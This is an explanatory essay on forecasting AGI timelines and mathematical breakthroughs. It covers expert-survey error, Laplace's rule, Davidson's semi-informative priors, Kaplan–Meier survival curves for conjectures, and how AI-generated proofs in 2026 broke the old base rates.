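Averaging several experts' dates cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves any error that they share. Suppose each expert's date is wrong by a personal error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 20 years, plus a shared error with a typical size of 10 years. If the personal errors are independent, the average of $n$ experts has a typical error of

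$$\sqrt{10^2 + \frac{20^2}{n}}$$

The typical error is about 22 years for one expert, 12 for ten experts and just over 10 for a hundred. Asking a thousand more would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining error is shared. You can't tell from the experts' answers how large this shared error is, because they could agree closely and all be wrong by decades.

Surveys combine answers in different ways. Some report the median date, which a few extreme answers barely change. When AI Impacts cleaned its data, the mean of Armstrong and Sotala's estimated dates moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues used more of what each person believed. They asked for three points on a probability curve, fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions.

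Other methods let the experts respond to each other. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s, experts answer a series of questionnaires and receive controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds (National Academies, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Feedback can correct a misunderstanding, but it also makes the answers less independent. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, with its 16% success rate, was an early Delphi study. Mullins cites J. Scott Armstrong's finding that forecasts experts agree on jointly are markedly less accurate than an average of separate answers.

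Experts can share errors because of beliefs that have little to do with technical knowledge. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that experts disagree about AI's future mostly because they hold different views about how technology develops over long periods, such as whether rapid growth tends to continue. If they are right, a survey of a thousand computer scientists who all expect past trends to continue is not much better than a survey of fifty.

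### How the wording moves a survey's answer

The wording of a question can push everyone's answer in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for every occupation was 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The 69-year gap is therefore more likely to reflect how people react to the two descriptions than the time businesses need to adopt the technology, which Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including.

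The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which there would be a given chance of success, and others for the chance of success by a given year. People who gave chances tended to imply later dates. For example, someone might name a year twenty years away as their 50% date, but give only a 30% chance when asked about that year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing differences can move the estimate for a single definition by 10 to 15 years. The survey combined answers from both formats, which gives a compromise between them but doesn't show which is more accurate.

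The median dates had also moved since the same survey a year earlier, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. Chance differences between samples can't explain this. Even if individual answers had a typical spread of 50 years, the average of 2,000 people would vary by only about one year from sample to sample. More likely, the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys changed many people's minds. The two dates for tasks are 13 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by more than six years.

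Forecasts have continued to move earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. They find the shift more convincing because several independent methods agree on it. The agreement adds some support, but the people behind the surveys, markets and models all saw the same new AI systems and could read each other's forecasts, so their errors are probably related.

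Different groups of people still disagree after each group's answers are pooled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's pooled date for day-long software tasks was nine years later than the superforecasters'.

### Whether experts tend to be too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins reached the same conclusion for long-range forecasts and found no shift in either direction as the horizon grew. But Mullins could measure the size of an error only for events that had happened, which excluded 39 of the 58 expert forecasts. The 19 that had come true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average. The experts had been too optimistic about the other 39, which had not come true.

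Whether experts seem too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on how someone chooses the forecasts. People who start with famous inventions and look up what experts said beforehand, as in the stories about Rutherford and the Wright brothers, will mostly find experts who were too pessimistic. Old lists of promised technologies include human hibernation, and will lead readers to conclude that experts are too optimistic. Kott and Perconti recognised a related problem in their own study, which left out technologies that arrived without anyone on their list having predicted them. They considered a missed technology as serious an error as a false promise.

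The low scores in their study suggest that forecasters were too early more often with weapons and vehicles than with information systems. With a few exceptions, predictions lost marks because the technology was not ready by 2020.

In AI, people who make public predictions tend to give earlier dates than the field as a whole. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because those with surprising views are keener to publish them. All six public predictions from before 1980 in its data put human-level AI less than 30 years away. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected it after 2014.

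More recently, surveyed experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise can't prove that the probabilities were wrong, but AI scores on three other tests in the tournament were also higher than both groups had expected. Adding twenty years to every predicted AI date, to correct for the failed public predictions of the 1960s and 1970s, would have made these forecasts less accurate.

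## Estimating the chance of success from years of failure

A forecaster who doesn't trust experts' dates can start from a field's track record instead. Dividing successes by years of work gave a hazard rate for the Millennium problems, but this doesn't work for a goal that nobody has reached. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had worked for 64 years without producing AGI. Dividing zero successes by 64 years gives a hazard rate of zero, which would mean they had no chance of ever succeeding.

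### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse of this problem, asking how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Success is still possible after 64 failures, just as a fourth sunrise is not certain after three.

His method divides the record into trials, each of which is one opportunity to succeed. Here a trial is a calendar year. Every trial has the same chance of success, $p$, but nobody knows what $p$ is, so Laplace began by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The failures then change the weights. A run of $n$ failures has probability $(1-p)^n$, which is tiny when $p$ is large, so a long run counts heavily against large values of $p$. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of $p$ under the new weights:

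$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

An easy way to remember the result is to start the count with two imaginary trials, one a success and the other a failure. After $n$ real failures, the count is one success in $n+2$ trials.

With 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

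$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked through this calculation and showed that it makes early success look far too likely, given how long ambitious research takes. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. With no failures yet recorded, Laplace's rule would have given the people there a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure would have been 99% if they had counted in months instead of years.

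Counting in months instead of years hardly changes the forecast for 2036, because 768 failed months with 192 still to come also give 20%. But the rule accounts for no reason for doubt except the failures so far. Davidson compares it to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for one more. Most buildings last much longer, and anyone who knows this should factor it into the guess. Laplace's rule becomes reasonable only when something has gone on for far longer than anyone expected, because the record then outweighs the starting assumption.

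### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's repair keeps the counting but changes the imaginary trials. Suppose they consist of one success and 299 failures. The chance of success in the first real year, which he calls the first-trial probability, is then 1/300, and after $n$ failures the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{300+n}$$

After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next 16 years, with the same cancelling as before, gives a 363/379 chance that all 16 fail. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure.

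He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a set of probabilities that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence, and this one is "semi-informative" because it includes a little general knowledge about research. For any first-trial probability $1/N$, the chance of success within the next $m$ trials, after $n$ failures, is

$$\frac{m}{N-1+n+m}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$. The formula also gives the chance that someone in 1956 should have assigned to AGI by 2020, which shows how surprising the 64 failures were:

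| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2020, judged in 1956 | Chance by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 2% | 0.5% |

Years of failure should greatly lower someone's estimate of the chance of success only if they had expected success by now. Someone who initially put the yearly chance of AGI at 1/300 would have given an 82% chance that it wouldn't arrive by 2020, so its absence lowers their yearly estimate by less than a fifth, to 1/364. The long history of failed attempts therefore doesn't show that AGI is very unlikely soon. In this model, a forecast well below 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from having believed, before anyone tried, that AGI would take many centuries.

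A forecaster must also decide how firmly to hold the starting belief. One imaginary success in 100 trials and ten in 1,000 both give a first-trial probability of 1/100, but the larger imaginary record takes more real failures to shift. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes, the yearly chance after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n/v)$. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/600 if $v$ is 0.1, to 1/150 if $v$ is 1, and to 1/105 if $v$ is 10. He thought the drop to 1/600 was far too large, because fifty failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100, and the drop to 1/105 was too small. He settled on values of $v$ between 0.5 and 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, changing $v$ from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

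The start date matters about as little. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2% if every year counts equally, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Weighting each year in proportion to its economic growth makes the period from 5000 BC to 1956 equivalent to only 220 modern years and gives a forecast of 2.7%.

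### Where the one in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters far more than the other two settings, and nobody can measure it. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
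| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

In "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson considers ambitious technologies the most relevant comparison for artificial general intelligence. He lists 11 scientific and technical achievements that took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. To allow for this, he cautiously gives a field only a 25% chance of success in its first century, which in his model corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year.

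The next two rows set upper limits. If scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies, and each had a high chance of success, the method would predict many transformative inventions, which few people expect. Davidson also counted only two inventions in history that changed work as much as AGI might, and AGI can't be more likely in a given year than some invention of that kind. The conjectures offer the best data, but he thought proving a theorem had the least in common with building AGI.

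He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His preferred range was 1/1000 to 1/100. Going from the bottom to the top of that range alone raises the forecast for 2036 in the earlier table from 1.5% to 8.9%.

### Counting research instead of years

Counting trials by calendar year gives 1957, when only a few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when 22,400 researchers published on it. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

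He defined a trial as a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs. Adding 1,000 researcher-years covers a wide new range of possible difficulty if the total so far is 1,000, but almost none if it is a million. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at that rate too, and each year then contains the same number of trials. That number is about four if growth is 4.3% a year, and more than ten if it is 11%.

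The next step is to set the chance per trial. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson treated this as normal. He chose the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% would get exactly the calendar-year forecast. For AI he used 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown at about that rate for twenty years. Each year of AI research therefore contained as many trials as about 2.5 years in a normal field. The 64 years of failure become 159 normal years, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

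$$\frac{40}{299+159+40} \approx 8\%$$

This is almost double the calendar-year figure. It is less than 2.5 times as high because the failures also count for more. The chance for the single year 2021 rises from 1/364 to about 1/186.

A recent acceleration raises the forecast further than steady fast growth does. If AI had grown at a normal 4.3% until 2020 and only then sped up to 11%, the record would contain 64 normal years of failure instead of 159, and the chance of success by 2036 would be about 10%. If the field had grown at 11% until 2020 and then stopped growing, the same number of researchers would add a smaller percentage to the total research each year. The 16 years to 2036 would count as only about 23 normal years, and the chance would be about 5%. A forecaster using this method therefore also has to forecast the field's growth.

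### Counting computation

AI also depends on computing power, which has grown much faster than the number of researchers. In a third version, a trial is a 1% rise in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

This version needs a way to convert growth in computation into years of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computation needed therefore halved about five and a half times while the total of AI researcher-years roughly doubled. Based on this, Davidson assumed that five doublings of computation were equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. A normal field takes about 16.5 years to double its total researcher-years, so one doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 years of research in a normal field.

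He started the count with one dollar's worth of computing in 1956. By 2020 the largest project was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had used roughly $4.6 million worth, and the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 100 billion. Together these changes amount to about 59 doublings, or 193 normal years of failure. For 2036 he assumed that the price would fall by another factor of 100, and he tried two levels of spending:

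| Largest project by 2036 | Further doublings | Worth in normal years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 11 | 36 | 7% |
| $100 billion | 21 | 69 | 12% |

Estimates from biology raised his central figure for this version to 15%. One assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a project used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he put at $10^{24}$ operations. Another assumed the same chance by the time a project used as much as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. The evolution estimate gave the higher forecast, 17% against 12%, even though its target requires far more computation, because for that estimate he counted failures only after projects had passed $10^{21}$ operations, or about two weeks of a human brain's activity. GPT-3 had used only 300 times that much, so there were few failures to count.

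### The forecast of 2021

To combine the versions, Davidson gave an initial weight of 30% each to years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then adjusted the weights for the failure up to 2020, so that any version that had made AGI look likely by then lost some of its share. He also worked out a low and a high case:

| | Low | Central | High |
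|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, in calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 18, although both use the same method and the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Davidson acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition. He meant the 8% as a starting point for someone who had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

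### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt had approached the same kind of problem in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he asked how to compare research projects when nobody knows how hard they are, even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old question about sums of primes. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people can estimate the cost.

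He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty $D$, an amount of total effort at which someone solves it and below which nobody does. The uncertainty is all about where $D$ lies. His test for real ignorance is that no tenfold range, such as from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing it. A simple way to express such ignorance is to choose a lowest plausible difficulty $x$ and a highest $y$, and to spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between them. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches $z$ is then

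$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to this chance. Spending $z$ without success rules out difficulties below $z$, so all the probability now lies between $z$ and $y$. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is then $\ln 2 / \ln(y/z)$, as long as $2z$ is no more than $y$.

Suppose a problem should take between 100 and one million researcher-years. Each of the four tenfold ranges starts with a 25% chance, and the prospects change like this:

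| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 30% |

To get a date, a forecaster needs to know how long the next doubling of the total will take. A field that has put in 10,000 researcher-years without success and grows at 11% a year will double its total in under seven years, with a 15% chance of success in that time. A second field that has put in the same total without success, but with a constant staff over fifty years, will need another fifty years to double its total and have the same 15% chance.

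Failure has opposite effects in the two methods. Under Cotton-Barratt's even spread, it makes the next doubling more likely to succeed, because the difficulty must lie below $y$ and fewer possibilities remain. Davidson's researcher-year version has no upper limit, so failure suggests the problem is harder than people thought and makes the next doubling less likely to succeed. Which method to use depends on whether the forecaster has good reason to set an upper limit. If the limit in the example were a billion researcher-years instead of a million, the chance of success in the next doubling after 10,000 would be 6% instead of 15%.

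Davidson recommended spreading the probability evenly where such a limit exists, and tried this for AGI. He spread 80% of the probability over the 20 orders of magnitude between $10^{21}$ and $10^{41}$ operations and kept 20% for anything beyond. This gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower level of spending and a 29% chance with the higher, which were among the highest figures in his report.

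An even spread of probability is wrong when people know part of the answer. If a slow but reliable method would solve the problem with 100,000 units of effort, a large share of the probability should be close to that figure. Cotton-Barratt also warns against judging a problem's difficulty from the first few parts researchers solve, because one remaining part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

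### Objections and replies

A reader of Epoch AI's guide to the model, on the forum LessWrong, called it useless. The reader argued that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, let alone something with a sensible probability that could determine the chances of all later trials. The objection about definition has a good answer, because a forecaster can choose the model's curve without defining a first trial. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within the first $t$ years is $t/(299+t)$. A forecaster can get the same curve by deciding that a field like AI has a 25% chance of success in its first century. The objection to the number itself is harder to answer, because somebody still has to choose the 25%, and choosing 9% instead would cut the forecast for 2036 by almost two thirds.

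Trials also differ in their chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because later work depended on earlier work, yet the simple model makes the first year the most likely one. To test how much this matters, Davidson split AGI into separate parts, each of unknown difficulty, and assumed researchers must complete them all. He kept the chance of finishing within the first century at about 25%. The calendar-year forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with 100. The forecast rises because success in the early years becomes almost impossible, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

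That reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many parts are left. If the forecaster knew that three independent parts were still missing after 64 years, even Laplace's generous rule would give each part a 20% chance of completion by 2036, and all three together only a 0.8% chance.

The method may also make any long-sought technology look likely. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the work, pointed out that the same prior should also fit technologies such as mind reading. Davidson replies to such objections that the inputs would differ. For example, alchemists began trying to turn lead into gold many centuries ago, few people work on it now, and a forecaster would consider it much more likely to be impossible. This is reasonable, but a forecaster who adjusts the inputs until the answers look sensible has not tested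 the method. A proper test, which Davidson suggested as future work, would apply the method to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and compare the results with what happened.

The most serious objection is that the method ignores visible progress. The best AI systems in 2021 were clearly far from AGI, so Davidson accepted that his near-term probabilities were too high. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI before 2026 should count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowered his central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

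By 2026, AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems and writing most of the leading companies' code, and Lifland and his colleagues thought AI might well match top human experts before 2028. The calendar-year formula can't take any of this into account. If nobody had met Davidson's definition of AGI by the end of 2025, the formula counts the years since 2020 as five more failures and gives a chance of 1/369 for 2026, slightly lower than the 1/364 for 2021.

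Davidson presented the result as a prior for people to revise, and he later built models of AI research in which he tried to measure the distance to the goal and the speed of approach. Both are easy to measure for some goals. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, rose so steadily for decades that a forecaster would have done better to extend the trend than to count the years without reaching some target. Counting years of failure suits mathematical conjectures better, because they have no such trend to extend and mathematicians have resolved enough of them for a forecaster to measure the first-trial probability instead of guessing it.

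## How long mathematical problems stayed open, before and after AI

To measure a hazard rate for conjectures, a forecaster needs to know when each one was posed and when it was settled. Mathematicians usually agree on both dates, so mathematics provides the cleanest test of a base rate. Conjectures that are still open are harder to handle, because nobody knows yet how long they will stay open.

### Counting problems that nobody has solved yet

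Suppose a forecaster has records of five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Years open so far, or until proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Proved |
| B | 30 | Still open |
| C | 50 | Proved |
| D | 90 | Proved |
| E | 150 | Still open |

The three solved problems stayed open for 53 years on average. That figure leaves out B and E, which are still unsolved, and E has already been open longer than any of the others. Counting B and E as if they were solved today raises the average to 68 years, which is still too low because both will stay open for longer than they have so far.

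The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way round the difficulty in 1958. The forecaster goes through the proofs in order of the conjecture's age and works out, at each one, what share of the conjectures still in the count survived. All five were open until the age of 20 years, when someone proved A, so four fifths survived. B leaves the count at 30 years, because nobody knows what will happen to it after that. Three were left when someone proved C at 50 years, and two of them survived. Two were left when someone proved D at 90 years, and one survived. The estimated share still open after 90 years is

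$$\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

The share is 80% after 20 years and 53% after 50, so it first drops below half at 90 years, which is the median wait. In general, if $n_i$ conjectures are still in the count at age $t_i$, and mathematicians settle $d_i$ of them at that age, the share still open after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

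B contributes only to the first fraction. The method assumes that B's later chances of being solved are the same as those of C, D and E at the same age, which would be wrong if newer conjectures tend to be harder or easier than older ones.

### A half-life of 117 years

In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) plots the share still open over time as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which is very close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. On that fit, about half of the conjectures would still be open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the share still open there was zero and an exponential never reaches zero.

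An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, here $\ln 2 / 117$, or 0.59% a year. That matches Davidson's one in 170 for conjectures and the 0.6% from counting Millennium problem-years. The constant rate is slightly surprising, because conjectures that survive for a century ought to be the harder ones, which should make the rate fall with age. But they have also survived into a time with far more mathematicians, which should make it rise, and the two effects may have cancelled out. If so, the 0.59% depended on how much work people were doing, even though the calculation used only dates.

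The list is also biased because it contains only conjectures that people remember. Bergal suggests that people may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it. If mathematicians had solved half of the conjectures from 1800 and forgotten half of the rest, two thirds of those on a modern list would be solved, and the hazard rate would look too high. But some conjectures may be famous because they were so hard to solve, which would make the rate look too low. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few cases.

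For 100 famous problems over six months, the expected number of solutions is

$$100 \times \left(1 - 2^{-0.5/117}\right) \approx 0.3$$

or roughly one every 20 months. Even if the biases had made the rate three times too low, the forecast would have been about one solution in six months.

### Thirty-two solutions in six months

djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on 2 December 2026, ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of proofs by AI systems and by people with heavy AI help. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

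The old rate fit the data reasonably well until 2026. It predicts about 20 solutions among 100 problems in those 34 years, which is compatible with a total below 32. Even the record year was plausible, since there was about a one in ten chance that at least one of the 34 years would have four or more solutions. But at that rate, the chance of 32 solutions in six months is less than one in $10^{50}$. Solving 32% of the problems in six months corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months.

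A ranking by mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, which is only loosely related to its importance or difficulty. Researchers mention a problem when they prove a special case or build on it, so busy subjects are likely to get more places in the top 100. A solution also prompts new papers about the problem, so a fair ranking has to stop counting mentions before the solutions appear. Also, anyone choosing in December 2026 which six months to study would naturally choose the last six. These flaws are far too small to explain the difference between 0.3 and 32, but they are good reasons not to use the 11-month half-life as a forecast for 2027.

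Apparent solutions also jumped on a different list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). AI models ranked the list by comparing pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273 and judging which was more important. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release in October contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. At the old rate, about three of them would be solved each year. However, ProofAtlas lists some closely related problems separately, so one proof may count twice, and it has dated notes on the current status of only 148 of the 500.

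A fixed list of problems would be better for measuring a hazard rate. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026. For each problem, it gives the probability that a public solution now exists and the earliest date the compilers could find for that solution. A forecaster could use those dates directly in a Kaplan–Meier curve. The list could still share one of the biases in the Wikipedia data if the compilers were more likely to think of a problem because someone had just solved it.

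### What happened when one model tried 4,000 problems

Counts of famous solutions rarely say how many attempts failed. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is unusually helpful because the company also disclosed the number of problems it had given to the model, which was about 4,000. The release consisted of 722 papers on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

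| What counts | Problems | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Even if all 17 had been full solutions and had turned out to be worthless, the rate of full solutions would still have been above 5%.

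OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells to the public. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. The average excludes failed attempts. If each of those cost the same, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

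OpenAI also said that almost every result came from one AI agent given one prompt. A month earlier, it had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The 5.9% is therefore the success rate of one fairly small attempt per problem, and it gives little evidence of how many of the other problems a larger attempt would solve.

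### Why the old rate failed

The 117-year half-life, like the rate for the Millennium problems, was measured in calendar years, and it came from a period when only people did the research. In 2026 AI systems began to do much of the research, and the amount done each year changed enormously.

Even before that, the number of years a problem had stayed open was a poor measure of the effort spent on it. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old in May 2026, when Howlett reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was trying to prove it, six months before it was proved. Because so few people were trying, many of the years without a proof were weak evidence that the problem was beyond reach.

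People who judged by experience instead of a formula made much the same mistake. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recounts his forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast computer program can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which turned out to be right. But in January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, and OpenAI's October release contained a proof. A week before Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026). AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems by then, so these forecasters had much better evidence than the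 old base rate, but they still updated too slowly.

### Would a rate per unit of effort have done better?

The obvious fix is to count attempts instead of years. The best early data come from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand questions that vary widely in difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two systematic trials by teams at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, one team used the Gemini model to go through 700 problems listed as open, solving four and finding old, forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another team's AI agent solved 9 out of 353, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

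Now suppose that a forecaster in May had somehow known that OpenAI would try 4,000 problems by October. The forecaster could have used either rate:

| Method | Full solutions expected by October |
|---|---|
| 0.59% per problem per year, for five months | about 10 |
| 2.5% per attempt, from the May trial | about 100 |
| What OpenAI reported | about 234 |

The rate per attempt is wrong by a factor of a little over two, and the rate per year by a factor of more than 20. The comparison is rough, because the May trial covered only Erdős problems that someone had already written in formal logic, while OpenAI's set ranged over most of mathematics. It also gives the forecaster a large part of the answer, the number of problems OpenAI would try, which very few people outside the company could have known in May.

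Attempts also vary in quality. The model that OpenAI used in October was much better than the ones available in January, and the wording of a request also made a difference. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. They then used the Pro version to solve an Erdős problem in January. A success rate per attempt has to account for both the model and the wording, and it goes out of date when a better model appears.

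Davidson's version, in which each trial is a 1% rise in the total work ever done, has a related difficulty. At the old hazard rate, solving 32 of 100 problems would take about 65 normal years. In a field whose total effort grows by 4.3% a year, that total would be about 15 times as large after 65 years. The wave of 2026 therefore fits this method if AI systems did about 14 times as much effective work in six months as mathematicians had done in all of history. That may be a fair description, but nobody measured the work. A forecaster who infers it from the number of solutions can make the method fit any rate, so the fit doesn't show that the method can predict.

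Forecasters still need a measure of effort that doesn't depend on the results. For human effort, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* makes a start with a set of open problems. Contributors estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried each one, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100, and guess how long the person best able to solve it would need. For AI systems, money and computing time are easier to record, but a forecaster also needs to know how much more each dollar buys as the models improve. Human effort may also fall. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told *Quanta* that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point.

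### Whether the easier problems went first

A high rate can't last if it comes from using up the easy problems, and there is good evidence that AI systems found some problems much easier than others. Quanta Magazine reports that most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other areas. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list, roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems by August 2026 that were as significant as the 68 Epoch AI selected for a harder test. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026) that the October release had brought nobody closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

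The data don't support the suspicion that AI systems mostly find counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's release was also about a fifth (78 out of 372).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence that AI was not solving only easy problems. Yudkowsky argued that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that people had for decades been naming this one in advance as a warning sign. The proof also shows that reputation is a poor guide to the order in which problems are solved, since thousands of less famous problems were still open when the most famous one in mathematics was proved.

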